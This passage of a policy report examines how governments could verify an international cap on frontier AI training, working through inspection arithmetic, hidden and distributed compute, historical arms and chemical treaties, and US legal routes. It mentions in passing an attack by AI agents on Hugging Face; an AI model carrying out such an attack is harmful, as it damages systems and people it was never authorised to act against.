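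Several layers of verification help a lot if they fail for different reasons. Suppose the taps, the meters and the chip logs each have a 60 percent chance of detecting a violation. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4^3, or about 6 percent. But if one hacker could corrupt all three together, that chance might be close to 40 percent.

Checks on where chips are could be ready sooner. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine methods the United States could put in place in about a year to confirm a chip's location, who is using it and what for. They focus on export controls but say the same methods could also help monitor an international agreement. One method checks location by sending a chip a coded question from a computer in a known place and timing the answer. Signals travel through optical fibre at about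 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. This can show that a chip is not on another continent, but not which building it is in.

The more demanding hardware would take longer. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin School report by Ben Harack and colleagues, makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics but still finds that states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues, whose paper has not been formally peer reviewed, think a determined cheat could probably get round the hardware layers until research and testing are much further along.

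Governments could start with cruder methods. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), verifying many agreements is feasible even at short notice, given strong political will and some cooperation from the country under inspection. More physical access can often make up for missing technology. For example, an inspector can unplug the cables between two halves of a data centre to show that the halves are not training one model together, without using a sophisticated device. However, some tools take a long time to set up, including data centres that both sides trust and a reliable record of who owns which chips.

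Pressure to start work on verification has been growing. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that leading figures from the major developers asked the US government in July to support tools for pacing automated AI development. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues call on Washington to speed up its work on verification, even though they are not sure that slowing AI would do more good than harm. This makes sense, because a government that puts off the work until it wants an agreement may have no way to check one.

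### One inspection of a private data centre

Suppose American inspectors visit a Chinese company's data centre at the end of a quarter, under an agreement that forbids training any model with more than 10^25 operations. The company declares 10,000 chips. It says it used them for one training run of 8 × 10^24 operations and for 1.9 × 10^25 operations of work for customers.

The inspectors begin by counting the chips and comparing their serial numbers with sales records. They then work out how much the site could have done in 90 days, assuming the usual speed of 10^15 operations a second and 40 percent use:

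10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

The company has declared 2.7 × 10^25 operations, so about 4 × 10^24 are unaccounted for. Broken or idle chips may explain the gap. But if the company used those operations to train its declared model further, that model's total would be 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the limit.

Power records show that the chips were busy almost all the time, so the inspectors look at individual chips. To do 4 × 10^24 operations within the quarter, the company would have needed at least 1,300 of its 10,000 chips, or 13 percent. If the inspectors pick m chips at random, the chance that they miss all of those is

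(1 − 0.13)^m

With 34 chips, it falls below 1 percent. So the inspectors need to examine very few chips, as long as no one has falsified the logs and each chip saved at least one copy during the secret work.

To match the logs with the declared run, the inspectors need the company's transcript. It contains trade secrets that American developers would want, such as the mix of training data and the settings that made the run succeed. The two sides therefore repeat part of the run on a small sealed cluster that both have vetted, and the only information that leaves the cluster is whether there was a match. Baker and colleagues list such clusters among the things that still have to be built.

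If the agreement also requires a capability test, the company has to load the whole model onto the sealed cluster. The parameters of a 100-billion-parameter model take up about 200 gigabytes, which fits on a thumb drive, and anyone who copied them would have the model. The inspectors also need to keep their questions secret, because a test of whether a model can help design a weapon contains knowledge that Washington doesn't want to give a Chinese company, and because the company could use the questions to prepare its next model for the test. The cluster would have to run the test without revealing the parameters to the inspectors or the questions to the company.

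Suppose that four of the 34 chips hold copies that match no declared run. The company says it rented those chips to the Chinese armed forces and cannot discuss the work. If the inspectors accept this, any company can hide a forbidden run by claiming it was military work, but if they insist on seeing the work, the Chinese government will probably expel them.

One compromise is to keep military work in a separate part of the building and restrict the connections between its chips. Shavit notes that running a finished model needs far less communication between chips than training does. With slow enough connections, the armed forces could use existing models there but would struggle to train a large new one, and the inspectors would only need to check the cables. The distinction between training and using a model is less clear than it was in 2023, however. Developers now improve models partly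 by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and then training them on the results, and much of that work looks like ordinary use.

The restriction would also come too late for this inspection. The inspectors can report that the site did more work than the company declared and that they could not identify the extra work, but they can't say the company broke the limit. The agreement would have to specify in advance what such a finding means. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, or make the refusal itself a breach. A company that knew of such a rule would be less likely to rent unlogged chips to the army.

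### Inspections that reveal too much

The armed forces' objection is an example of a problem that has defeated many arms agreements. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose theory of superpower collusion came up earlier, argue that monitoring has to make a state's weapons transparent enough to show that it is complying, but not so transparent that it becomes easier to attack. Let a be the least access that would convince the inspecting side, and b the most that the other side can safely allow. An agreement is possible only if

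a ≤ b

Inspections must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that they threaten its security. "Why Arms Control Is So Rare", a 2020 paper by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, finds this trade-off in Iraq's dealings with weapons inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War, in the great powers' arms competition between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Iraq had some reason to fear the inspections, since American intelligence used the UN's visits in the 1990s to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

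AI looks like a hard case because inspectors would need extensive access, but states can safely allow little. Inspectors would need it because permitted and forbidden training use the same chips and buildings. But an inspector who learns how a data centre gets its power and cooling also learns how to disable it, and a rival state could use that knowledge to carry out the sabotage strategy described by Hendrycks and colleagues. A rival that stole a model would also gain years of work in one file.

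Inspections could harm a country more than mutual restraint benefits it. In the earlier example of two governments facing a shared accident, a country whose rival held back got 3 if it also held back and 2.5 if it raced. If inspections reduced its payoff by more than 0.5, through lost secrets and new vulnerabilities, it would do better to leave the agreement and race, even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

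Cryptography may ease the trade-off. According to an article in Lawfare, one party can run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result to another without revealing anything else. A company could then show that a training run stayed below the limit while keeping its training methods secret, so the inspecting side would need less access. The sealed cluster in the example would also reduce the access needed, but by physical means.

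But the proof covers only the data that the company puts into the program. To rule out other work at the same site, inspectors still need taps, meters or physical access, which reveal the most about how the site operates. Both governments would also worry that an inspection system could be used for other purposes. For example, a chip that reports its activity might also respond to a shutdown command. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

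### Could embedded evaluators report to a foreign government?

Embedded evaluators, the outsiders whom Amodei wants to place inside frontier developers, could catch some of what short inspections miss because they would be there every day. They could notice when a project disappeared from the schedule or a group of engineers stopped talking about their work. They could also confirm that nobody had tampered with the meters or swapped the chips before an inspection.

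An evaluator with an employee's access would also see research plans, failed experiments and methods that no rival had discovered, and would still know them after leaving. Granting such access would go against American policy. In June the Commerce Department cut foreign nationals off from two finished Anthropic models, so it is unlikely to let a Chinese official watch the company train the next one.

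Chinese rules would need to change as well. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, says Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but no rule gives independent outsiders an ongoing presence inside a laboratory. China's latest AI safety framework asks developers to validate safety during training, but it is guidance and gives evaluators no right of access.

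Each government could instead have evaluators from its own country inspect its companies, then pass the findings to its rival. This would protect secrets much better, but each side would have to trust the other's evaluators. Chinese law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, so Washington would wonder whether a Chinese evaluator was free to report a secret state project. Beijing would have similar doubts about an American evaluator whom Anthropic had let in voluntarily and could ask to leave.

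A mixed team from countries that both governments trust might work better, particularly if it could answer only an agreed list of questions, such as whether any run had passed the limit. Its members would have to accept a long ban on working for other developers, and both governments would still suspect the other of recruiting them as spies. Foreign evaluators are most plausible after the two countries have tried less intrusive methods. Until then, domestic evaluators could be useful to the rival as potential whistleblowers.

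### Hidden chips and scattered training

None of these methods works at a site that nobody has declared. One way to find such a site is to track chips. Shavit would have the countries that produce them record every chip from the factory to its owner, so that no one could build up a secret stock. The records would have to be extremely good. If a country had a million advanced chips and inspectors could account for 98 percent of them, 20,000 would be missing, twice as many as it takes to perform 10^25 operations in a month. The United States knows roughly how many chips its own companies have sold, but it would need access to China's factories to know how many China has made. Neither government has a full record of the chips smuggled before any agreement.

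Each side could also look for the buildings that house the other's chips. Ten thousand chips need roughly 15 megawatts of power and give off almost all of it as heat, which satellites and electricity records may reveal. *How to Catch a GPU* cites evidence that investigators can detect a site with computing power equal to 10,000 H100s, but cautions that the figure comes from a single analysis using public information. It doesn't show how small a site would have to be to escape notice, or how well a government could hide one on purpose. For example, a data centre inside a steelworks might not stand out, because a steelworks already uses a lot of power and gives off a lot of heat.

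Even a site with a thousand hidden chips, drawing about 1.5 megawatts, could reach Scher and colleagues' cap of 10^24 in a month, or a cap of 10^25 in about ten months. If 10,000 chips were near the limit of what investigators can find, a smaller site could break either cap undetected. Intelligence agencies are probably better at finding hidden sites than public researchers, but they don't publish how much better.

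A company could also divide one training run among many small sites. This used to be impractical because the sites had to share their results after every step. For a model with 100 billion parameters, each update is about 200 gigabytes. If a step takes ten seconds, each site has to send 20 gigabytes a second, which requires an exceptional connection. Newer methods let each site work alone for hundreds of steps before sharing results. If the sites share every 500 steps, each needs to send only 40 megabytes a second, which a good office connection can handle. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model this way on three continents. By the usual formula, that took about 6 × 10^22 operations, well below most proposed caps but above the level at which Scher and colleagues would require approval.

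A cheat who scatters the chips makes the run less efficient and has to let more people know about it, and somebody still has to buy thousands of chips. Inspectors could restrict the outside connections of declared data centres, which would make it harder to use them in a secret run. Small undeclared sites would be much harder to spot, especially if they were in other countries or if the company rented them under false names. Scher and colleagues' 16-chip rule is aimed at sites like these.

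Research into better training methods leaves still fewer traces, since a few people with a modest number of chips can do much of it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments might check limits on that research, and warns that its findings could guide evaders. Secret progress would also make hidden chips more useful, so inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller sites.

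## How have earlier agreements treated private industry?

Governments have argued since the First World War about what private companies may make and what those companies must show to foreigners. The nuclear and chemical weapons treaties brought international inspectors into private plants, and the Montreal Protocol took a profitable product off the market. But the League of Nations never brought a treaty on private arms makers into force, and negotiators failed to add inspections to the ban on biological weapons. The attitude of the leading companies explains part of the difference, though governments' own interests probably explain more.

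### The League of Nations and private arms makers

After the First World War, many people accused arms manufacturers of encouraging wars for profit. The US State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)* gives the League's founding text of 1919, in which members agreed that private manufacture of "munitions and implements of war is open to grave objections". The clause asked the League's Council to advise on how to prevent the "evil effects", while considering the needs of members that couldn't make their own weapons, but it placed no duty on any company.

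Countries without arms factories became one of the obstacles because they had to buy abroad and would depend on the great powers' state arsenals if private companies stopped producing. The League tried to regulate the arms trade first and, according to Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, put off drafting anything on manufacture until it had seen the result. In 1925, 35 states signed a convention on the trade, according to the Mundaneum, a Belgian archive. Importing countries complained that its published figures would expose what they bought, while countries with their own factories would reveal nothing. Too few states ratified the convention for it to take effect.

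In December 1926 the League of Nations Council appointed a commission to draft a convention on private arms manufacture. Its members could not agree on a single text in August 1928 (Hansard, 1928), but they had a draft by March 1930 (Hansard, 1930). The disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in 1932 then took up the subject. The League's *Progress Report to the General Commission* (1933) shows delegates still divided over how much arms makers should publish, who should supervise them and whether to limit their output. A later League draft applied "complete equality of treatment" to private and state factories, so a government could not have escaped the rules by nationalising its arms makers.

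Germany left the disarmament conference in October 1933, and governments that feared a war soon wanted more from their arms industries. *The British military-industrial complex in history* (Edgerton, 2008) describes Britain's campaign against private arms makers as the greatest of the interwar peace movement, and it led to a Royal Commission. But Maurice Hankey, one of the country's most senior defence officials, supported the private firms and later helped write a defence white paper that largely ignored the Commission's recommendations (Arming All Sides, *The Arms Trade on Trial*, 2014). The United States did adopt binding domestic rules, and began to supervise its arms manufacturers in 1935 without waiting for a treaty, according to a League of Nations document.

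The League had more success with drugs. Its 1931 convention, which came into force in 1933, limited the manufacture of narcotics, including by private companies, to what each country needed for medicine and science. Spain's delegate, Salvador de Madariaga, wanted the disarmament conference to learn from this, and the League of Nations (1933) studied whether the same controls would suit arms. A government could estimate how much morphine its hospitals needed without considering other countries, but the number of shells its army needed depended on how many its neighbour had.

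### Nuclear safeguards and civilian operators

Private companies came late to nuclear technology. American law kept reactors under government ownership until 1954, so the companies that later built power stations entered an industry the state already controlled.

In 1946 the United States proposed giving all dangerous nuclear work to an international body, much as the MAGIC proposal would do for AI. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. A common explanation, reported in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), is that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. China's state media now make the same complaint about American proposals to slow AI.

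The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 let the superpowers and the three other countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them. Other members promised not to acquire any and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their civilian nuclear material. A private electricity company in Japan could continue its business, but it had to record its uranium and plutonium, report them through its government and admit inspectors.

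These checks amount to strict bookkeeping, and they have limits. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. If a plant handles 8,000 kg a year and can measure it to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is

8,000 kg × 0.01 = 80 kg

or ten bombs' worth. Inspectors therefore rely on cameras and seals as well as measurements. Power meters at data centres have the same weakness.

During negotiations over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, West German and Japanese companies worried that inspections would lead to commercial espionage. They objected more strongly to the unfairness of inspecting them but not their American competitors, who were exempt because the United States was allowed nuclear weapons. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear plants to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Britain made a similar offer. The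 treaty also says that safeguards must not hamper economic or technological development.

The IAEA can't punish violators itself. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the agency reports violations to the UN Security Council, which decides whether to impose sanctions. Its inspectors also missed some secret programmes. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's in 2002, and *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that the discovery of Iraq's in 1991 depended partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

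Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may supply nuclear material to countries without nuclear weapons only if it stays under safeguards. This rule made it harder for countries outside the treaty to obtain material, but it didn't stop India, Israel and Pakistan from building bombs. North Korea joined the treaty, then announced its withdrawal in 2003. The United Nations does not recognise that withdrawal as legitimate, according to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, but North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006.

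The UN General Assembly called for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1961, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in 1967, an example of the collusion between rivals that Coe and Vaynman describe. The treaty mainly restricted other countries and did not require either superpower to close a weapons plant.

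### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Companies that have never made a weapon have duties under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), because many ordinary chemicals can also be used to make poison gas. The treaty sorts these chemicals into three lists, or schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. A company's duties depend on how many tonnes it handles.

| Schedule | Example and its civilian use | A plant declares its work above | Routine inspections apply above |
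|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nitrogen mustard, a cancer drug | 100 grams a year | 100 grams a year |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of some inks | 1 tonne a year | 10 tonnes a year |
| 3 | Phosgene, a raw material for plastics | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |

(A few Schedule 2 chemicals have lower thresholds.) A factory that makes 50 tonnes of phosgene a year must file a declaration but isn't subject to routine inspections. The draft compute cap by Scher and colleagues has similar tiers.

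Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check that a plant's chemicals match its declaration. The company may cover equipment or papers that would reveal a trade secret, as long as it finds another way to answer the inspectors' questions. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory, whether or not the site has been declared. No government did so in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing.

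The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose 193 member companies had more than 90 percent of American capacity for basic chemicals, backed the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than a decade. Its president said that senators acted surprised whenever he came to argue for the treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Federation's *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective* sets out the association's case. The International Council of Chemical Associations, which represents the industry worldwide, says the convention had its "full and unconditional support".

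Chemical companies had several reasons to support the Chemical Weapons Convention. They had helped negotiate the text, which gave them a chance to limit inspections that might expose their secrets. They also wanted to improve a reputation damaged by Agent Orange and industrial accidents. Once the treaty was about to come into force without the United States, American exporters also stood to lose customers if the Senate refused to ratify it, because members had to stop trading Schedule 1 chemicals with non-members immediately and Schedule 2 chemicals after three years.

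Smaller companies were less enthusiastic. Opponents claimed that the Chemical Weapons Convention would affect as many as 7,700 American companies, while supporters estimated about 2,000. The Federation of American Scientists' *Main Positions and Issues* summarises opponents' fears that paperwork would burden small manufacturers most and that any inspection could become industrial espionage. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* called the treaty unverifiable, unenforceable and a burden to business. The treaty's thresholds partly answer the complaint about small companies, since a business that buys a few drums of a listed chemical rarely reaches them. The complaint about verification is stronger, because Syria joined in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons. Members eventually suspended some of its rights.

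In 1972, governments promised to keep negotiating a ban on chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force on 29 April 1997, and a separate act of Congress imposed duties on American companies. Unlike the European AI rules, the convention has no military exemption, and it forbids governments as strictly as companies to make chemical weapons.

### Biological weapons and the protocol that failed

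The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) came into force in 1975 without inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, secretly ran an enormous weapons programme until defectors exposed it. Governments responded by studying possible checks in 1991 and began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995.

Biology is harder to inspect than chemistry because quantities mean so little. If a bacterium divides every half hour, then after ten hours it has

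2^20 ≈ 1 million

descendants. A company could destroy an illegal stock before inspectors arrived and regrow it from a single tube. The tanks that grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. A threshold in tonnes, like the one for phosgene, would miss a small but dangerous stock.

Drug and biotechnology companies feared that inspections would expose their trade secrets. A production strain or the method of growing it may have taken years of research to develop, and an inspector could carry away a sample on a glove. The companies also feared that a visit would make the public think they were suspected of making weapons. In 1994 a poorly handled foreign visit to a Pfizer plant, which the State Department had coordinated, made the industry even more wary.

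Even so, the industry would accept extensive declarations and challenge inspections, Seachrist reported in the trade publication BioWorld. In a challenge inspection, a government that suspected a violation would have to present its evidence. The industry opposed random and routine visits, arguing that they were unlikely to catch cheaters.

In July 2001 the United States rejected the whole draft protocol. Wasil and colleagues attribute this to concern about proprietary information. American officials did give that reason, but they also said that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put national security at risk, and the government had its own biodefence laboratories to protect. If companies' objections had been decisive, Washington could have pressed for a version limited to declarations and challenge inspections. Commercial secrecy weakened the draft and gave officials a respectable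 argument against it, but it doesn't explain why they abandoned the negotiations.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) still has no inspectorate. The chemical industry's example suggests that the negotiations to create one might have gone differently if industry had helped to plan inspections earlier. Chemical companies did this kind of work before their treaty was finished. Biologists did it after the BWC negotiations had failed, when the Washington think tank CSIS invited more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers to plan trial inspections of plants like their own.

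### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers put in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. An international convention followed in 1985, but it mainly required governments to cooperate on research. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 was the first agreement to impose cuts, and it came into force at the start of 1989.

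DuPont, an American company, made 20 to 25 percent of the world's CFCs. It led the industry's opposition to controls until the mid-1980s, according to Smith (1998). In 1986 it changed position and supported worldwide production limits (*DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone*, Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, 1986). DuPont (1986) explained that neither the market nor regulation had given companies enough reason to sell substitutes.

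Maxwell and Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont was pursuing its own interests when it supported international limits on CFCs. The discovery of the ozone hole had made domestic regulation more likely. An American rule alone would have let foreign competitors keep selling CFCs, while an international one would force customers everywhere to buy something else. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and DuPont was well placed to sell the replacements.

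DuPont's support had limits, though. Smith describes a company that lobbied for a binding agreement from 1986 to 1988 and wanted it to be stronger than planned. *Du Pont*, a hostile account from Greenpeace, quotes the company telling Congress in 1987 that no immediate crisis demanded "unilateral regulation". On 4 March 1988, its chairman wrote to senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. Three weeks later, after an international panel of scientists reported that ozone was disappearing faster than expected, DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. These dates fit Maxwell and Briscoe's account better than Smith's. DuPont wanted a rule that also covered its competitors, but it agreed to give up the product only when the scientific case became very hard to resist.

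No international inspectors visited the plants. Governments reported national figures and had to keep within limits on each country's consumption, which the treaty defines as

consumption = production + imports − exports

The Montreal Protocol's limits on CFC production worked fairly well because there were few producers to count. Atmospheric measurements provided an independent check. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one CFC, and others later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the authorities there acted.

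The treaty also gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade with non-members. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year, and later had to stop importing products that contained them. Poorer countries got more time to phase out CFCs and, from the early 1990s, money to help them do it. Countries with at least two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption had to ratify the treaty before it took effect, so no country had to cut its use alone while the big consumers waited.

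The 1987 Montreal Protocol only required members to halve their CFC consumption over about ten years. Falkner (2005) calls it a partial and in many ways unsatisfactory solution, and gives industry much of the credit for strengthening it between 1988 and 1995, including the companies that used CFCs as well as those that made them. Electronics manufacturers, for example, found ways to clean circuit boards without CFCs, which made a complete ban much easier to accept.

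### The five agreements compared

The times in the last column start from the first official signal that led to each agreement. For the Montreal Protocol, that signal was the 1985 convention, although the scientific warning came eleven years earlier.

| Agreement | What companies had to stop or reveal | What industry wanted | Who inspected | What happened to outsiders | Time to a binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
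| League drafts on arms makers | Nothing internationally; drafts proposed publishing output | To keep producing and exporting | Nobody | Nothing | Never, after about 15 years of work |
| NPT | Record nuclear material and report it | Secrecy, and equal treatment with American competitors | The IAEA | Supplies only under safeguards | 9 years |
| CWC | Stop any weapons work; declare listed chemicals | A treaty, with protection for trade secrets | The OPCW | Members restricted trade in listed chemicals | 25 years |
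| BWC | Stop any weapons work; reveal nothing | Declarations and challenge inspections at most | Nobody | No trade penalty in the treaty | 6 years for the ban; never for inspections |
| Montreal Protocol | Cut, then end, CFC production | Worldwide rules and a market for substitutes | Nobody; governments reported figures | Members stopped buying their CFCs | 4 years |

Industry's support helped the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol, but governments also had little to lose. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, and by the early 1990s it was ready to give up its chemical weapons too. The Montreal Protocol affected products such as refrigerators, which no army depended on for its strength. The League of Nations, by contrast, asked governments to restrict an industry that they expected to need in the next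 war, and they refused. Bessent calls America's AI laboratories "our shield", which is close to how Hankey saw Britain's arms makers.

### A general-purpose product that anyone can copy

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the NPT and the CWC as the strongest precedents for binding AI rules with inspections. The CWC is a good model in one respect, because it regulates products with many legitimate uses without banning them.

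Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention first changed its lists of chemicals in 2019, 22 years after the treaty took effect and after attackers had used the nerve agent Novichok in England. The treaty worked reasonably well in the meantime because a chemical doesn't become more dangerous every year. A compute threshold would be badly out of date much sooner. The Montreal Protocol offers a better procedure, because a two-thirds majority can tighten existing cuts for all members without new ratifications. The United States and China would probably want vetoes instead.

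AI models are closer to bacteria than to uranium in how easily they can be copied. Anyone with the parameters can make another copy in minutes, which Hatz notes has no direct parallel in nuclear technology. Governments had a similar problem with encryption software. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how knowledge of encryption spread through academic papers and open-source programs until governments had largely dismantled their export restrictions by 2000, and draws a close parallel with open-weight models.

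The parallel with encryption is strong for rules on who may use a finished model and weaker for limits on training. A programmer could write encryption software on a home computer, but a frontier developer needs thousands of chips in a large building. Until the training run ends, inspectors have something physical to look for, as they do when a country enriches uranium. After that, a single leak of the model could undo the limit, whereas inspectors who find forbidden nerve gas can still destroy it. An AI agreement would therefore have to act earlier than the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) does.

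### Few leading companies, and nothing else to sell

Frontier AI development is concentrated in a few companies, as CFC production was in the 1980s. This makes the companies easier to count and bargain with, and several already say they want common rules. DuPont's record is a reason to read such statements carefully, because a company can sincerely support a worldwide limit while opposing any cut it would have to make alone or soon.

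Concentration also gives AI companies political weight, and they have more at stake than DuPont did with CFCs, which brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue. If governments capped AI training, Google and Alibaba could rely on their other businesses, but frontier models are almost the whole business for OpenAI and Anthropic.

The biggest difference from the Montreal Protocol is that AI has no substitute. Customers bought CFCs to keep food cold, and the damage to the ozone layer was a side effect, so chemists could look for a gas that cooled without causing that damage. The AI abilities that customers pay for are often the same ones that worry governments. For example, a model that can find software flaws on its own is useful to both a bank's security team and a thief.

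Under a cap, AI companies could still sell improved versions of their existing products or narrow systems for medicine and driving, which the draft by Scher and colleagues allows. Regulation might also create demand for safer designs that nobody can yet sell at a profit, as DuPont said of CFC substitutes in 1986. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) suggests financial arrangements could help too, because the Montreal Protocol succeeded partly by compensating those who stood to lose. But none of this would satisfy customers or defence ministries that wanted a more capable general model.

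### Time, and how a limit would end

Even the fastest of these agreements might be too slow. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a model that takes 10^25 operations when governments first signal their interest would need

10^25 ÷ 3^4 ≈ 1.2 × 10^23 operations after 4 years

10^25 ÷ 3^9 ≈ 5 × 10^20 operations after 9 years

The 16 chips that the draft by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored could do the first in about seven months and the second in less than a day. If negotiators took as long as they did over the NPT, then by the time they finished a treaty on data centres, the same training might need only enough hardware to fit in a cupboard. A shock could speed them up, as DuPont reversed its position within three weeks of denying that it needed to. The agents' attack on Hugging Face hasn't made governments act faster.

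Most supporters of an AI limit expect to lift it one day, so an agreement would also need conditions for ending it. Finke examined the exit terms of treaties including the NPT, the BWC and the Montreal Protocol, and found that none sets out conditions for ending the whole agreement. These treaties didn't need them, since nobody planned to bring back CFCs, for example. Finke recommends a fixed period for the AI limit, after which a new organisation would specify the conditions for raising it.

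Finke would also let a country leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build. The remaining members could start building before the country that left could pull far ahead. The NPT requires only three months' notice, but a country that leaves it to build a bomb still has to produce the material, whereas a country that leaves an AI agreement would already have the chips.

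## How does an agreement between leaders become a rule that binds a company?

A promise between Trump and Xi would not bind OpenAI or Alibaba until their governments turned it into orders the companies had to obey. In the United States, a limit on training would almost certainly need an act of Congress. China's leaders could move much faster, but outsiders would have trouble telling whether their order was still in force.

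### What a president can sign alone

A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 seats in January, according to Lau and colleagues, so a treaty with China would need 11 Republican votes even if every Democrat backed it. A president can instead ask both chambers to approve an agreement by ordinary legislation, as presidents do with trade deals. Richard Nixon did this in 1972 with an interim agreement that capped American and Soviet missile launchers. Congress can write the duties on companies into the same law.

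A president can also sign an executive agreement on his own authority. Trump could quickly sign one with Xi, and it could bind the United States internationally, but it would give him little new power over American companies. In 1952 Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to avert a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him return them because no statute authorized the seizure. Google's lawyers would cite that case if a president ordered the company to stop a training run because of an agreement with Xi.

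Executive agreements sometimes change what companies can do. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a deal with Iran that moved American companies' claims against the country from American courts to a tribunal. But the Court relied heavily on Congress's long acceptance of such settlements, and Congress has no similar history of letting presidents cap private research.

Even a Senate-approved treaty usually needs a further law before it binds a company. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that American courts can enforce a treaty duty only if the treaty itself was meant to work that way or Congress passes a statute. Setting prison terms or funding inspectors also requires a statute.

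### The chemical weapons act and its warrants

The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing act until October 1998. Inspectors first visited an American commercial plant in May 2000, three years after the treaty came into force.

The act made it a crime for anyone in the United States to make or keep chemical weapons, required companies to file reports, and set fines for refusing an inspection. It also had to deal with the Fourth Amendment, which protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. Its procedure works like this:

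1. American officials ask the plant's owner for consent.
2. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, they ask a judge for an administrative warrant. They have to show that the treaty covers the plant and that they selected it fairly, but they don't have to suspect it of anything.
3. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection demanded by another government, they need a criminal search warrant based on probable cause.

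An AI law could copy this. Routine checks of declared data centres would need only a fair way to choose which ones to inspect. A Chinese accusation about an undeclared site would be harder to act on, because American officials would have to show a judge probable cause, and their only evidence might be a satellite picture and an informant whom China refused to name.

The act also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. If Congress put the same clause in an AI law, a president could use it to keep inspectors out of any data centre with a defence contract.

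Judges would also decide how far the law reached. In 2014 the Supreme Court threw out the chemical weapons conviction of Carol Anne Bond, who had put toxic chemicals on the door and mailbox of a woman having an affair with her husband. The Court ruled that Congress had not clearly meant the chemical weapons law to cover a local assault. A developer accused under a vaguely worded AI statute would similarly argue that Congress had not clearly meant it to cover what the developer did.

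### Could existing powers stop a training run?

| Route | Who has to act | Could it stop a training run in the United States? |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | President and two-thirds of the Senate | Usually only after Congress passes an implementing law |
| Agreement approved by Congress | President and both chambers | Yes, if the law includes the ban |
| Executive agreement | President | Not by itself |
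| Export controls | Commerce Department | Probably not, but they can keep foreigners away from the model |
| Emergency economic powers | President | Only where there is a foreign interest to block |
| Defense Production Act | President | Not directly |

The June directive to Anthropic is the best example of what export controls can do. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter. Lawfare explains that such a letter imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public comment that normally precedes a rule. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

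Commentators first had to guess at the legal basis. Just Security thought the most likely basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence for activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* later reported that the letter cited a different section of the act, on interim controls for emerging technologies.

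The directive reached people inside the United States through the deemed-export rule, which treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as an export to that person's home country. A Harvard Law Review essay questions whether the rule fits, because a customer who uses a model receives its answers, not the model. The essay suggests that the department might have done better to add the models to its formal list of controlled items.

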